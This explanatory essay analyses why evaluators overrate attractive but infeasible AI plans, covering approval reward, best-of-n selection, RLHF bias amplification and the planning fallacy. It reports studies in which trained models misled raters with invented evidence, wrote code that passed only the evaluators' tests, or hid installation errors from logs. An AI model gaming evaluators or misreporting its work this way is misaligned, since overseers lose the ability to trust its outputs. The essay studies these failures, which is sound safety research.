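# Why human evaluators reward attractive but infeasible plans proposed by AI

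## What does it mean to reward a plan before anyone has tried it?

Developers train many AI systems on human ratings, so that the kinds of output people rate highly become more common. When the output is a plan, the evaluator (the person rating it) usually scores it before anyone has carried it out, and has to guess from the text whether the steps are possible and whether they lead to the goal. If evaluators overestimate some kinds of plan, training leads the system to produce more plans that please people but do not work. Writers on AI safety raised versions of this worry in 2012, about imagined systems far cleverer than their users. It now applies to ordinary language models, some of which developers already train to write research plans.

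The simplest setting is an AI that can only talk. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) was the first full treatment of the idea, and it defines an Oracle AI as one that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". The *Oracle AI* wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of the early discussion, credits Nick Bostrom with the name. Such a system is attractive for its safety, since people still decide whether to do what it recommends.

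When someone asks what to do, the answer is a plan, a sequence of steps meant to lead from the present situation to a stated goal. Holden Karnofsky, of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had a similar idea in mind when he argued for "tool AI", software that works out a good course of action and displays it, as Google Maps displays a route, for the user to follow or ignore. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) calls such a system a planning Oracle. A chatbot that drafts a plan for its user also fits this description, even if the same model runs code or browses the web in other settings.

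### Three ways a plan can be infeasible

Suppose a bakery asks for a plan to halve its electricity bill within a year.

One plan has the bakery pay for new equipment with a government grant that closed to applicants last spring, so nobody can carry it out. Another moves all the baking to the night, when power is cheaper. The bakers can do every step, but the year's electricity bill falls by only 5%, because most of the electricity goes to the refrigerators, which run around the clock. The last plan replaces the ovens and refrigerators and covers the roof with solar panels. It would halve the bill, but it costs four times what the bakery can borrow.

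People call all of these plans infeasible, but evaluators need a different kind of knowledge to catch each one. They can look up whether the grant is closed. To rule out the solar panels, they need a price and a budget. To see the problem with the night baking, they have to predict how the world will respond to steps that are all possible, which is the hardest of the three to do without trying the plan. Most of the experimental evidence concerns this last kind of failure.

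### Where the reward comes from

The training at issue is reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system by trial and error so that it collects more reward. A chess program collects reward by winning games, but an Oracle AI only produces text, which has no score until somebody assigns one.

Evaluators can reward some answers by comparing them with a known right answer or checking them with a program, as with a formal proof or code that must pass a set of tests. They can reward others after waiting to see what happens. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes an Oracle AI that predicts which company's shares will do best over the coming week, then receives a reward based on where that company ranked. Otherwise, the reward depends on whether a person who reads the answer approves of it.

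An open-ended plan can seldom be checked against a known correct answer, and waiting to see how it turns out has its own problems. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider asking an Oracle AI which of several research projects is most likely to succeed. If a funder pays only for the project the Oracle AI picks, nobody learns how good the pick was, because there is nothing to compare it with. They suggest also funding a project drawn at random from the same list, and rewarding the Oracle AI according to how much better its choice turns out. The funder then has to pay for two projects and wait as long as the research takes, and Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge that the final comparison may still be a matter of opinion.

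Approving a plan is quicker than waiting to see its results. *MONA* (2025), a paper on a training method for AI agents, uses the term approval reward for a reward that does not depend on the observed consequences of an action. The reward may come from people's preferences or scores, a hand-written rule, or a model of human ratings. Leaving out consequences is meant to keep an agent from learning a chain of actions that produces a high score by means its developers never wanted, which can happen when reward depends on outcomes.

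*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) criticizes rewarding an AI based on approval before the fact, which it calls "human prejudgement". Its examples include an expert who judges a health assistant's advice or a proposed experiment without seeing the results. Silver and Sutton argue that such rewards usually limit what an AI can achieve, because it cannot discover strategies that the rater fails to appreciate. Their argument concerns good plans that raters undervalue, but the same mistake can lead raters to overvalue bad plans. Silver and Sutton would still let people supply rewards based on results. Someone who eats a cake and reports that it was tasty gives a reward grounded in the world, while an expert who judges the recipe before anyone has baked the cake does not.

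Rewarding a plan on a judge's approval, before anyone has tried it, can look quite reasonable in practice. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write research plans. They grant that the ideal test of a plan is to carry it out, but they rejected that test as slow and expensive, and as infeasible in fields such as medicine. Instead, they used other models to extract a research goal from each of 6,872 published machine-learning papers and to list ten things that a valid plan for that goal must contain. During training, a frozen copy of the original model checked every new plan against the ten items and seven general guidelines, including that the plan should have no overlooked flaws and be efficient in cost and effort. The reward was based mainly on the share of items that passed.

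No one ran any experiments during this training, and a model evaluated the plans in place of a human. Afterward, human experts preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's for 70% of the research goals. They also found the trained model's plans more likely to lead to better outcomes, which is encouraging, but this is a forecast because they too judged the plans only on paper.

### How approval becomes training

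When the approval comes from people, developers usually put a reward model between the evaluator and the AI, because paying people to judge every output during training would cost too much. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes the stages of the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People first rate a collection of outputs, often by choosing the better of two answers to the same request. Developers then train the reward model on those ratings to predict how people would judge an output that nobody has rated. Finally, the AI produces new outputs, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the AI towards whatever scores well.

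Nobody carries out a plan at any of these stages. If the raters preferred the night-baking plan to a dull one about the seals on the cold-room door, the reward model learns to score such plans highly, and the AI learns to write them.

Wen and colleagues distinguish between whether an output is correct, how a person with limited time judges it, and how the reward model scores it. For plans, these correspond to the true value (what the plan would achieve if someone carried it out), the judged value (what the evaluator thinks it is worth) and a prediction of the judged value. The reward model can mispredict the evaluator's judgment, and the evaluator can misjudge the plan. More ratings and a larger reward model help only with the first error, because even a perfect prediction of the evaluator's judgments would reproduce the evaluator's mistakes.

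Let $J(p)$ be the judged value of a plan $p$ and $T(p)$ its true value. Approval reward is based on $J(p)$, but the user gets $T(p)$. Overrating every plan by the same amount doesn't change the ranking, so the plan with the highest $J$ still has the highest $T$. The harm comes from errors that differ from plan to plan, especially those that favour a recognisable type of plan, because an AI can learn to produce plans of that type.

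Training also reinforces features of plans that nobody meant to reward. In early runs, Goel and colleagues saw their model's plans grow much longer. A longer plan is more likely to address each item on the list, and language models acting as judges tend to give longer plans higher scores anyway. They responded by strictly limiting the final plan's length. An unjustified appearance of thoroughness is harder to detect and limit than length.

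### Keeping the best of *n* plans

One can apply an approval reward without training anything. In best-of-*n* selection the AI writes *n* plans, the evaluator or a reward model scores each of them, and the user receives the one with the highest score:

$$p^* = \arg\max_{i \in \{1,\dots,n\}} J(p_i)$$

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the field from a statistical point of view, notes that choosing the best of a set of candidates works with almost any model and needs no extra training. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports results for choosing the best of 2,048 candidates.

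In the bakery example, with invented figures, the AI writes four plans. Better seals on the cold-room door would cut the bill by 10%, second-hand refrigerators by 25% and new lamps by 5%, and the evaluator judges all three correctly. The night-baking plan would also cut it by 5%, but the evaluator assumes that the ovens use most of the power and estimates a saving of 50%. Best-of-four selection picks the plan the evaluator rates highest, so this one misjudgement is enough to leave the bakery with the night-baking plan and a saving of 5%. A plan drawn at random would have saved about 11% on average.

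Choosing the best-scoring of many outputs goes wrong because of errors in the scoring. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every output correctly is optimal for best-of-*n* selection, for any *n*. With an imperfect reward model, adding candidates helps at first and then hurts, because each one is another chance for an output to suit the model's errors. *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (2024) reports an experiment in which small reward models, trained on between 1,000 and 4,000 examples, chose among growing numbers of answers, and a larger reward model scored the chosen answers. The scores rose with the number of candidates up to a point, then fell.

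That experiment bears only on the first kind of error. The larger model stood in for human opinion, so a falling score means that the small models no longer matched the evaluator's judgments. The experiment did not test whether those judgments were right.

Best-of-*n* selection is also a reasonable small-scale model of training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which relied on a similar stand-in, compared it with reinforcement learning and found much the same relationship between the reward model's score and the stand-in's score under both. In practice, selection leaves the AI unchanged, while training changes the AI to fit the evaluator's preferences, so that it writes the night-baking plan on its first attempt.

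### Honest error and deception

The bakery example doesn't require an AI that intends to mislead anyone. Even if the AI predicted a large saving from each of the four plans, selection would still pick the one the evaluator was most wrong about.

A different system might predict that night baking will hardly change the bill but propose it anyway, because evaluators reward such plans. That system is deceptive, while the first is honestly mistaken. The evaluator sees the same text from both and gives both the same score, and training then strengthens whichever process produced the text.

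Early writers mostly worried about AI that would deceive people. Stuart Armstrong, in *Tools versus agents*, points out that people cannot judge the raw actions in a very capable AI's plan and so depend on its summary of them. If the plan's score depends on how people react to the summary, a disastrous plan with an appealing summary can score highest. One commenter replied that the need for consent also has a good effect, because a plan to kill everyone is useless to an AI whose operators would refuse it. This is true, but approval removes only the plans that people recognise as bad.

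Another commenter objected that Armstrong assumes an opaque system, and that people could inspect the reasoning of a transparent one. Yudkowsky doubts that inspection would help much. A chess computer's full reason for recommending a move is a search tree with billions of branches. If a planning Oracle proposed a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people may be unable to confirm even that the protein folds as claimed. (Structure-prediction programs such as AlphaFold have since made the folding much easier to check, though not the cure.) Requiring the AI to explain itself does not solve the problem. *MONA* allows an agent to argue for its action before the approval is given, but warns that this can make the agent more likely to exploit the approval itself.

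A search over plans can have the same effect as deception even if nothing in the search is trying to deceive anyone. Eli, a forum commenter, sketched an Oracle AI that would generate hundreds or perhaps millions of plans, rank them with a model of the user and display the top few. Eli nearly proposed ranking the plans by how likely the user was to approve them, but realised this would favour plans that deceive the user, so the sketch ranks them by how much the user will like them instead. Eli still lists as unsolved the risk that the search will find plans that exploit blind spots in the model of the user.

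Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary training has this effect, using answers and programs rather than plans. They trained one small language model to answer questions about long passages and another to write code, then hired 45 people to check the outputs, allowing three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. After RLHF, people accepted the outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often, depending on the set-up, while correctness barely improved. In one question-answering set-up, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65%.

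The programming half shows how this happened. Evaluators in a pilot study had tested programs with two or three simple inputs, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests of each problem. It learned to write code that was partly wrong and harder to read but still passed the evaluators' own tests. The question-answering model learned to support wrong answers with selected or invented evidence. Its training had only favoured arguments that a reward model scored highly, although the result looks like lying from the outside. Wen and colleagues call the result "unintended", meaning that the developers did not intend it. The experiment does not show what, if anything, the models were aiming at.

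A detector that reads a model's internal state did not help either. Wen and colleagues found that it did no better than chance on outputs from ordinary RLHF, though it had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed code when given a trigger.

The models were small and the evaluators were in a hurry, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current systems or to patient experts. But these evaluators could run the code, while the evaluator of a plan has only the text. The evaluator can ask the AI where the plan is weakest, but does not know whether the AI is honest. An honest planner may well name the refrigerators, while a deceptive one will name something harmless.

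## Why does choosing the best-rated plan favour plans that are overrated?

An evaluator has to choose between two plans. Plan A has a benefit of 100 if it works and nothing if it fails, and its real chance of working is 5%. Plan B has a benefit of 30 if it works, and its real chance is 80%. The evaluator estimates these chances at 40% and 85%. Each plan's value is its benefit multiplied by its chance of working.

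| Plan | Payoff | Real chance | Judged chance | True value | Judged value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 5% | 40% | 5 | 40 |
| B | 30 | 80% | 85% | 24 | 25.5 |

The evaluator picks plan A, which is worth 5, over a plan worth 24. People can carry out every step of plan A, but it usually fails.

The evaluator overestimated both plans' chances of success. If both overestimates had been five percentage points, the evaluator would have valued A at 10 and B at 25.5, and chosen correctly. A large payoff also increases the effect of errors in the estimated chance of success. Each percentage point of overestimation adds 1 to the judged value of A but only 0.3 to that of B. With B valued at 25.5, the evaluator will choose A if they put A's chance of success above 25.5%.

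Why someone would mistake a 5% chance for a 40% chance is a question for psychology. But whatever causes such mistakes, choosing the best-rated plan tends to favour plans that evaluators have overrated.

### When the mistakes are random

Even if evaluators favour no particular kind of plan and guess too high as often as too low, they should expect the plan they rate highest to turn out worse than they estimated. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed this in *The Optimizer's Curse* for anyone who picks the option with the highest estimate. That estimate is highest partly because the option is good and partly because its error happened to be positive.

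Their simplest example has three options, all worth zero, whose estimates scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so someone who picks that option expects 0.85 and gets zero. With 30 such options, this average shortfall is about 2, according to a textbook passage quoted in the forum post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

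The problem shrinks when the options really differ. In a correction to their paper (2007), Smith and Winkler give the figures for three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart: the average disappointment is 0.54, and the chooser finds the best option 73% of the time. At three standard deviations apart, the disappointment is 0.07 and the chooser is right 98% of the time. (The original paper had put the disappointment at one standard deviation at only 0.22, because of an error in the simulation.)

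An AI's plans also differ in merit, so a model of plan selection should let both merit and error vary. Write the judged value as the true value plus an error:

$$J = T + \varepsilon$$

Let $T$ and $\varepsilon$ be independent, each following a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). An average plan is then worth 0. The variances of independent quantities add up, so $J$ has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$. The highest of 10 draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.54 on average, which makes the average judged value of the best-rated plan out of 10

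$$1.54 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 2.18$$

To find out how much of this is merit, note that $T$ and $\varepsilon$ have the same distribution and enter the sum in the same way. On average, each must account for half of any given total:

$$\mathbb{E}[T \mid J] = \tfrac{1}{2}J$$

So the evaluator thinks the best-rated of 10 plans is worth 2.18, but its true value is 1.09. With 100 plans, the highest draw is 2.51 on average, the judged value is 3.55 and the true value is 1.77, so the disappointment grows from 1.09 to 1.77. But the user is still better off choosing from 100 plans than from 10, and much better off than with a plan drawn at random.

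Worse judges make search less useful without making it harmful. If $\sigma_T$ and $\sigma_\varepsilon$ are the standard deviations of merit and error, then

$$\mathbb{E}[T \mid J] = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}\,J$$

When the errors are spread twice as widely as the merits, only a fifth of the judged value is real. The best-rated of 10 plans is then worth 0.69, and the best-rated of 100 is worth 1.12. A flawless judge would have picked plans worth 1.54 and 2.51.

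This reassuring result depends on the bell curve. If enormous errors are much more common than enormously good plans, nearly all of the very highest scores come from errors, and the best-rated plan in a huge batch is little better than an average one.

### When evaluators share a mistake

Random errors affect all plans alike. But suppose the evaluator in the two-plan example, like most other evaluators, overrates every plan that promises a big prize. A larger batch of plans gives this systematic error more chances to decide which plan is chosen.

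Say that 5% of the plans an AI writes belong to a bad type that evaluators always rate top. The chance that a batch of $n$ plans contains at least one of them is

$$1 - 0.95^n$$

The chance that a batch contains at least one plan of this type is 40% for a batch of 10 and 99.4% for a batch of 100, and whenever it does, such a plan wins. We can estimate the resulting loss by assuming that these bad plans are worth 0, the same as an average plan, and that evaluators judge all other plans with the random errors described above.

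| Plans in the batch | True value of the winner, random errors only | Chance of at least one bad plan | True value of the winner, with 5% bad plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5% | 0 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 14% | 0.51 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 40% | 0.65 |
| 30 | 1.44 | 79% | 0.31 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 99.4% | 0.01 |

A bigger batch helps up to about eight plans, because it is more likely to contain a very good one. Beyond that, each additional plan makes the expected result worse. With 100 plans, the user does hardly better than by picking one at random, even though the top rating tends to rise as the batch grows.

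The assumption that evaluators always give the overrated type of plan the top rating is extreme. If they instead add 2 points to every plan of that type, and those plans vary in merit as much as the others do, the type makes up about one in eight plans with a judged value of 2 and about half of those with a judged value of 4. The type is still overrepresented at the top of the ranking, but more search still leads to better choices on average, because evaluators can tell better plans of the type from worse ones. More search becomes harmful when the overrating is large compared with the real differences that evaluators can detect, or when nearly all plans of the type are bad.

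One way to tell random from systematic error is to show the winning plan to a new evaluator. If the errors are random, the new evaluator's score for the best of 10 plans will average 1.09, half of what the first evaluator gave it. If the errors are systematic, the new evaluator will rate the plan as highly as the first did. For the same reason, averaging the scores of four independent evaluators raises the true value of the best-rated of 10 plans from 1.09 to 1.38 when errors are random, but does not correct a mistake that all four make.

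### Training raises the share of overrated plans

Unlike selection, training can raise the proportion of the AI's plans that are bad above 5%. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives when this happens and by how much. The paper is about sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with a user's false beliefs, but its central theorem holds for any property of an output, including whether a plan is of an overrated type.

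They analyse an idealised form of RLHF in which the AI earns reward but pays a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour. The best solution to this trade-off gives each output $y$ a new probability:

$$\pi_\beta(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{base}}(y)$ is the probability that the original model writes $y$, $r(y)$ is the reward, and $\beta$ measures how hard the training pushes towards reward. Suppose that every plan of the bad type earns one unit of reward more than every other plan. Training then multiplies the odds of getting a bad plan by $e^\beta$. If 5% of the original model's plans are bad, the share rises to 28% at $\beta = 2$ and to 74% at $\beta = 4$. At $\beta = 4$, a user who asks for a single plan will usually get a bad one, even without best-of-*n* selection.

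When rewards vary within each type, the change in the share $p$ is

$$\Delta p = \frac{p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over plans of the bad type, $m_0$ is the average over the others, and $Z$ is the average over all plans. The share rises exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. If the original model never writes such plans, $p$ is 0 and there is nothing to amplify.

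Under light training, the type of output with the higher average reward gains. Under heavy training, the exponential gives so much weight to the highest rewards that a few outputs can determine which type gains. Shapira and colleagues point out that rare outputs with extremely high rewards can increase a behaviour even if outputs with that behaviour earn less on average. Evaluators may therefore find most grandiose proposals silly and still end up with an AI that writes them, provided that they rate a few very highly. Shapira and colleagues also prove a similar result for best-of-*n* selection, where larger batches put more weight on the highest-rated outputs.

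The formula describes the ideal end point of training, and it only redistributes probability among outputs the original model could already write. Still, Shapira and colleagues found in computational experiments that reward models often favoured agreement over correction, and that this preference shifted behaviour in every configuration they tried. On their account, optimisation amplifies a bias already in the reward, and that bias comes from people's preferences when the reward is based on them.

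### Tests with people

Wen and colleagues ran an experiment with 7-billion-parameter models that bears on whether evaluators share mistakes that training can exploit. For each task, they sampled 250 questions, and evaluators judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which. The researchers calculated the false-approval rate, the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so that the rates before and after RLHF would be comparable.

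| Task and source of the training reward | False approval before RLHF | False approval after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions; reward model trained on judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions; reward model trained on chatbot users' preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs; passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

These figures are hard to explain by random error. If evaluators' errors were random, a reward model could not have learned to predict them, and an AI trained against it could not have learned to produce outputs that new evaluators would misjudge. In the question-answering task, the evaluators who judged the final outputs had not provided the ratings used to train the reward models, but they made the same sort of mistake as the people who had.

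Wen and colleagues also ruled out some other explanations. Between 71% and 90% of the evaluators, depending on the set-up, made more errors after RLHF than before, so the result did not come from a few gullible people. People checking programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's code (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for it, so laziness does not explain the errors either. When Wen and colleagues used the same training method but rewarded the models for actual correctness, correctness improved and wrong outputs misled people far less often. This points to the flawed reward as the cause.

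The three-minute time limit doesn't explain all of this, because it applied only to the final evaluators. One of the reward models for question answering had learned from people told to do their best with no time limit, and false approval still rose by 24 points.

Later work has found a similar pattern in other kinds of output. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured four forms of misleading language: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. After RLHF, more than 80% of the model's responses received the top rating of 5, which the paper reports as a 48% increase. All four forms became more frequent on its marketplace benchmark. This is weaker evidence about plans than it may appear, because the paper counted misleading language, and a vague plan can still work. Nobody in any of these experiments judged a plan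 and then tried it.

### What the evaluator cannot see

Evaluators can make systematic errors without being careless or irrational. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, studied evaluators who see only part of what an AI does. They assume that such an evaluator forms a belief about what happened and rates the behaviour by its expected value under that belief. If $o(s)$ is what the evaluator sees when the AI's behaviour is $s$, and $B$ is the evaluator's belief, then

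$$J(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid o(s))\, T(s')$$

The evaluator's rating is the average true value of everything that could have produced what they see, weighted by how likely they think each possibility is. Lang and colleagues prove that ordinary RLHF on such ratings favours the behaviour that looks best to the evaluator, even with unlimited data.

In the paper's main example, an AI agent installs software on a user's computer, and the user sees only a log. A failed installation produces an error message in the log unless the agent has added a command that suppresses it. A user who sees no message cannot tell whether the agent skipped the installation or tried, failed and hid the error. If the user thinks skipping is much more likely, a hidden failure gets a better rating than a visible one, and training teaches the agent to hide errors. A user who is suspicious enough removes this incentive.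 In simulations, the agent changed its behaviour at exactly the level of suspicion that the theory predicted.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation: compared with the truly best behaviour, the AI makes the evaluator overestimate it more, and gets a higher rating. They also describe the opposite problem, overjustification, where the AI sacrifices real value to keep the evaluator from underestimating it. Their illustration is a doctoral student who has an hour a week with an adviser and spends all of it proving that last week's work got done, which leaves no time to discuss what to do next. They prove that if the best-looking behaviour is not truly best, and the truly best behaviour does not look best, then an AI that learns the best-looking behaviour must show at least one of these problems. (The proof assumes that the same behaviour always produces the same observations.)

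The evaluator of a plan is in a worse position than the user in the example, because the log showed the user part of what had happened, while none of the plan has happened yet. Suppose a plan includes the sentence "this step fails if the landlord refuses permission". Deleting that sentence would not make the plan more likely to work, but most evaluators would probably give it a higher score. Overjustification also has a counterpart in planning, when an AI passes over the best plan because a worse one is easier to justify in writing.

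Partial observation would do no damage if the evaluator knew exactly how the AI chooses its behaviour and reasoned perfectly about the consequences. The ratings would then lead to the right behaviour, but Lang and colleagues call this unrealistic. Without that knowledge, someone who reads one polished plan tends to judge it as though it had been picked at random, when it may have been chosen over a hundred others because evaluators were likely to approve of it.

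### Reinterpreting ratings

If developers knew what evaluators mistakenly believe, they might still be able to learn from the ratings. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) explains the idea with an early experiment in which an AI was supposed to make a simulated robot hand grasp a ball. Evaluators watched videos and sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. Ordinary training rewards the AI for putting the hand there. A developer who knows that the evaluators believed they saw a grasp can instead treat their approval as approval of grasping.

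Lang and Forré assume that people value behaviour for certain features. Carried over to plans, with $w_k$ as the weight that the evaluator gives to feature $k$, $f_k(p)$ as the extent to which plan $p$ really has that feature, and $b_k(p)$ as the extent to which the evaluator believes it does, the true and judged values are

$$T(p) = \sum_k f_k(p)\, w_k \qquad J(p) = \sum_k b_k(p)\, w_k$$

A developer who has the ratings $J$ and knows the beliefs $b_k$ can work out the weights $w_k$, then combine them with the real features to get $T$. In the bakery example from the previous section, the high rating for night baking would be evidence that the evaluator values halving the electricity bill.

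This works only if the evaluator's beliefs vary enough to separate the features. If an evaluator believes that all detailed plans are careful and all careful plans are detailed, their ratings cannot show which quality they want, however many they give. The same problem arises in the installation example. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the user's ratings cannot show how much they object to the suppression itself. Lang and colleagues tested a version of RLHF that accounted for the user's beliefs, using four simulated cases where ordinary RLHF had failed. It found the best behaviour in three of them, though the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, it still learned to hide errors.

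Real developers would not know the evaluators' beliefs exactly either. Lang and colleagues show that when the ratings separate the features, small errors in the developers' model of those beliefs cause only small errors in what they infer people value. Lang and Forré relax the requirement further. They suggest building the model of human beliefs from the internal representations of a large AI model, but their paper is theoretical and they have not tried this.

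In a simulation, a computer can check whether the robot hand is really holding the ball, but nobody knows in advance whether a new plan would halve the bill. That is one of the real features $f_k(p)$ a developer needs in order to apply the weights to the plan. Modelling beliefs can therefore help to discover what evaluators want, but somebody still has to forecast which plan would deliver it.

### Correcting the scores

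Comparing plans instead of scoring them, a common first response to the optimizer's curse, removes only some errors. In the usual model, the probability that an evaluator prefers plan $a$ to plan $b$ depends only on $J(a) - J(b)$, so it makes no difference whether the evaluator is generous or strict overall. Comparisons also let an AI learn from a batch of plans that are all poor, since one will usually be better than another. But they do not cancel an error that affects one plan more than the other, so they remove a shared mistake about a type of plan only when both plans are of that type. Asked to compare the two plans at the start of this section, the evaluator would still prefer A, by 40 to 25.5.

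A more powerful correction adjusts the scores themselves. Smith and Winkler recommend treating each estimate as uncertain and using Bayes' rule to combine it with what the evaluator already knew about similar options. If true merit and estimation error vary by the same amount, this means halving every score. The evaluator would then expect 1.09 from the best-rated of 10 plans and would get that on average, so the plan would no longer tend to disappoint. But halving every score leaves the ranking unchanged, so the evaluator still picks the same plan.

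When some scores are more reliable than others, the option with the highest score may not be the best choice. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrated this with ten boxes of gold coins. One box is accurately labelled 50. The labels on the other nine can be wrong by up to 19 coins in either direction, and the highest is 60. All nine contain 45 coins. Someone who knows how unreliable those nine labels are should suspect that the 60 is mostly luck and take the box labelled 50.

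Plan A is in a similar position. Suppose the evaluator has records of 200 ambitious plans that they gave a 40% chance of working, and 10 of them worked. They can then lower their estimate for plan A from 40% to 5% and choose plan B. This corrects for both systematic and random error, but it requires a record of outcomes for similar plans.

Companies that run online experiments have such data, but the correction still takes some care. They test many versions of a page on users and adopt the one that did best, so its measured benefit is too high on average. Mudd et al. (2025) propose a Bayesian correction and note that the bias is largest when measurements are noisy, the bar for selection is high and the true effects are small. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, compared several corrections and found that a simple plug-in estimate did best when the versions differed a lot,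 while cross-fitting, which uses separate parts of the data to choose a winner and to measure it, did best when they were similar. All of these methods need measured results, which an evaluator who approves a plan in advance does not have.

Developers can also correct for a known bias without data on how plans turn out, if the bias attaches to a recognisable feature. Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty for agreeing with the user that is just large enough to keep training from making agreement more common than it was in the original model. This works because the text usually shows whether an answer agrees with the user. Developers could similarly penalise a plan's length or the size of its promised payoff, but they would mark down some plans that are long for good reason or would deliver a large payoff. No such feature marks plans that seem sound but will fail, since these are the plans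 evaluators have trouble recognising.

Such a penalty also only keeps the share of bad plans from rising. If the share stays at 5%, someone who uses the uncorrected scores to pick the best-rated of 100 plans will still have at least one bad plan among the options 99.4% of the time.

Another commenter on the forum post objected that adjusted estimates are still estimates, so choosing the highest may bring the same problem back. This is too pessimistic for random errors, since a correct adjustment leaves no disappointment on average. But the objection is serious when the adjustment covers only the biases that somebody has noticed. Once developers have penalised length and extravagant promises, the plans with the highest corrected scores will tend to be those that benefit from some other mistake, and further training will make such plans more common.

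## What makes people overrate an appealing plan?

In the two-plan example, the evaluator gave plan A a 40% chance of working when its actual chance was 5%. Psychologists have studied how people can make mistakes like this because they are too optimistic about how a project will go, want a plan to work, or know too little to see what is wrong with it. Most of the experiments used students and concerned coursework, medical tests or household devices, and none of the ones below involved an AI. Each result applies better here the more closely its participants resemble someone who reads a plan and rates it.

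### Optimism about one's own plans

The planning fallacy is the tendency to believe that one's own project will go as planned while knowing that most similar projects ran late. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named it in 1979. In 1957, the planners of the Sydney Opera House expected to finish it in early 1963 for $7 million. A scaled-down version opened in 1973 and cost $102 million. Large public works are poor evidence of what people believe, though, because their promoters may deliberately understate the costs to win approval.

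Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, looked for the same error in everyday tasks, where nobody had a budget to win. They telephoned 37 psychology students who were close to finishing their honours theses and asked when they would hand them in. Four had not finished when the researchers stopped keeping records two semesters later. The other 33 had predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5. The students also predicted when they would finish if everything went as badly as it possibly could, and about half missed that date too.

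The same thing happened with smaller tasks, though the gap was sometimes only a day or so.

| Task | Predicted days | Actual days | Share finished by the predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honours thesis | 33.9 | 55.5 | 30% |
| School assignments | 5.8 | 10.7 | 37% |
| Tasks outside school, such as fixing a bicycle | 5.0 | 9.2 | 43% |
| School projects, with students thinking aloud | 6.0 | 7.1 | 44% |
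| One-hour computer tutorial | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29% |

These students believed their predictions. On average, they were 74% sure of finishing the school assignments in the second row in time, twice the share who did. Buehler and colleagues told some of them in advance that the study would compare predictions with results, and those students' predictions were just as optimistic. *Backward planning*, a later paper on the same bias, notes that researchers have since documented it for a wide range of personal, academic and work-related tasks.

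The recordings of students thinking aloud suggest where the optimism comes from. On average, 71% of a student's remarks described how the work would proceed, 3% mentioned something that might get in the way, and 1% recalled a past problem. The students were telling themselves a story in which each step led to the next. When they explained why a past project had taken longer than they expected, they blamed causes that were unlikely to recur, more so than when they explained a friend's similar delay. An AI's plan gives its reader the same kind of story, already written.

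A bias that affects every estimate equally doesn't change how plans rank. The thesis predictions came fairly close to this, since students who predicted later dates tended to finish later, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times. For the everyday tasks, the correlation was only 0.36 to 0.48, so anyone who used those predictions to pick the quickest project would often have chosen the wrong one.

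### Evaluators as observers

All these students were forecasting their own work, whereas an evaluator who rates an AI's plan is usually judging a plan that someone else made and that someone else may carry out. Buehler and colleagues suspected that the planning fallacy disappears in that position and tested this with 123 new students.

Each observer read about a student who had a week or two to finish the computer tutorial. All the observers saw the deadline and the student's own prediction. Some also saw the student's written thoughts about getting it done, some saw how early the student had usually finished past assignments, and some saw both. The students took 6.8 days to finish, while they had predicted 5.5 and the observers predicted 8.5.

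The observers were therefore too pessimistic, by slightly more than the students were too optimistic, and they were no more accurate. Their predictions missed by 2.7 days on average against 1.8 for the students, a difference that chance could explain. But they did think about obstacles. Between 34% and 59% of them, depending on the group, mentioned something that might delay the student, compared with 10% of the students themselves. Buehler and colleagues suggest that the students were busy planning, while the observers were assessing whether a prediction was credible. (A premortem, in which people imagine that a plan has failed and explain why, tries to produce the same attention to obstacles on purpose.)

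This is evidence that the planning fallacy doesn't explain why a hired rater with no stake in a plan overrates it. The fallacy is a more plausible explanation when the evaluator is also the user. A bakery owner who likes an AI's plan and rates it highly is about to carry it out, and may already be imagining how the year will go. Buehler and colleagues did not study people who adopt someone else's plan, so it isn't clear whether such people forecast like planners or like observers.

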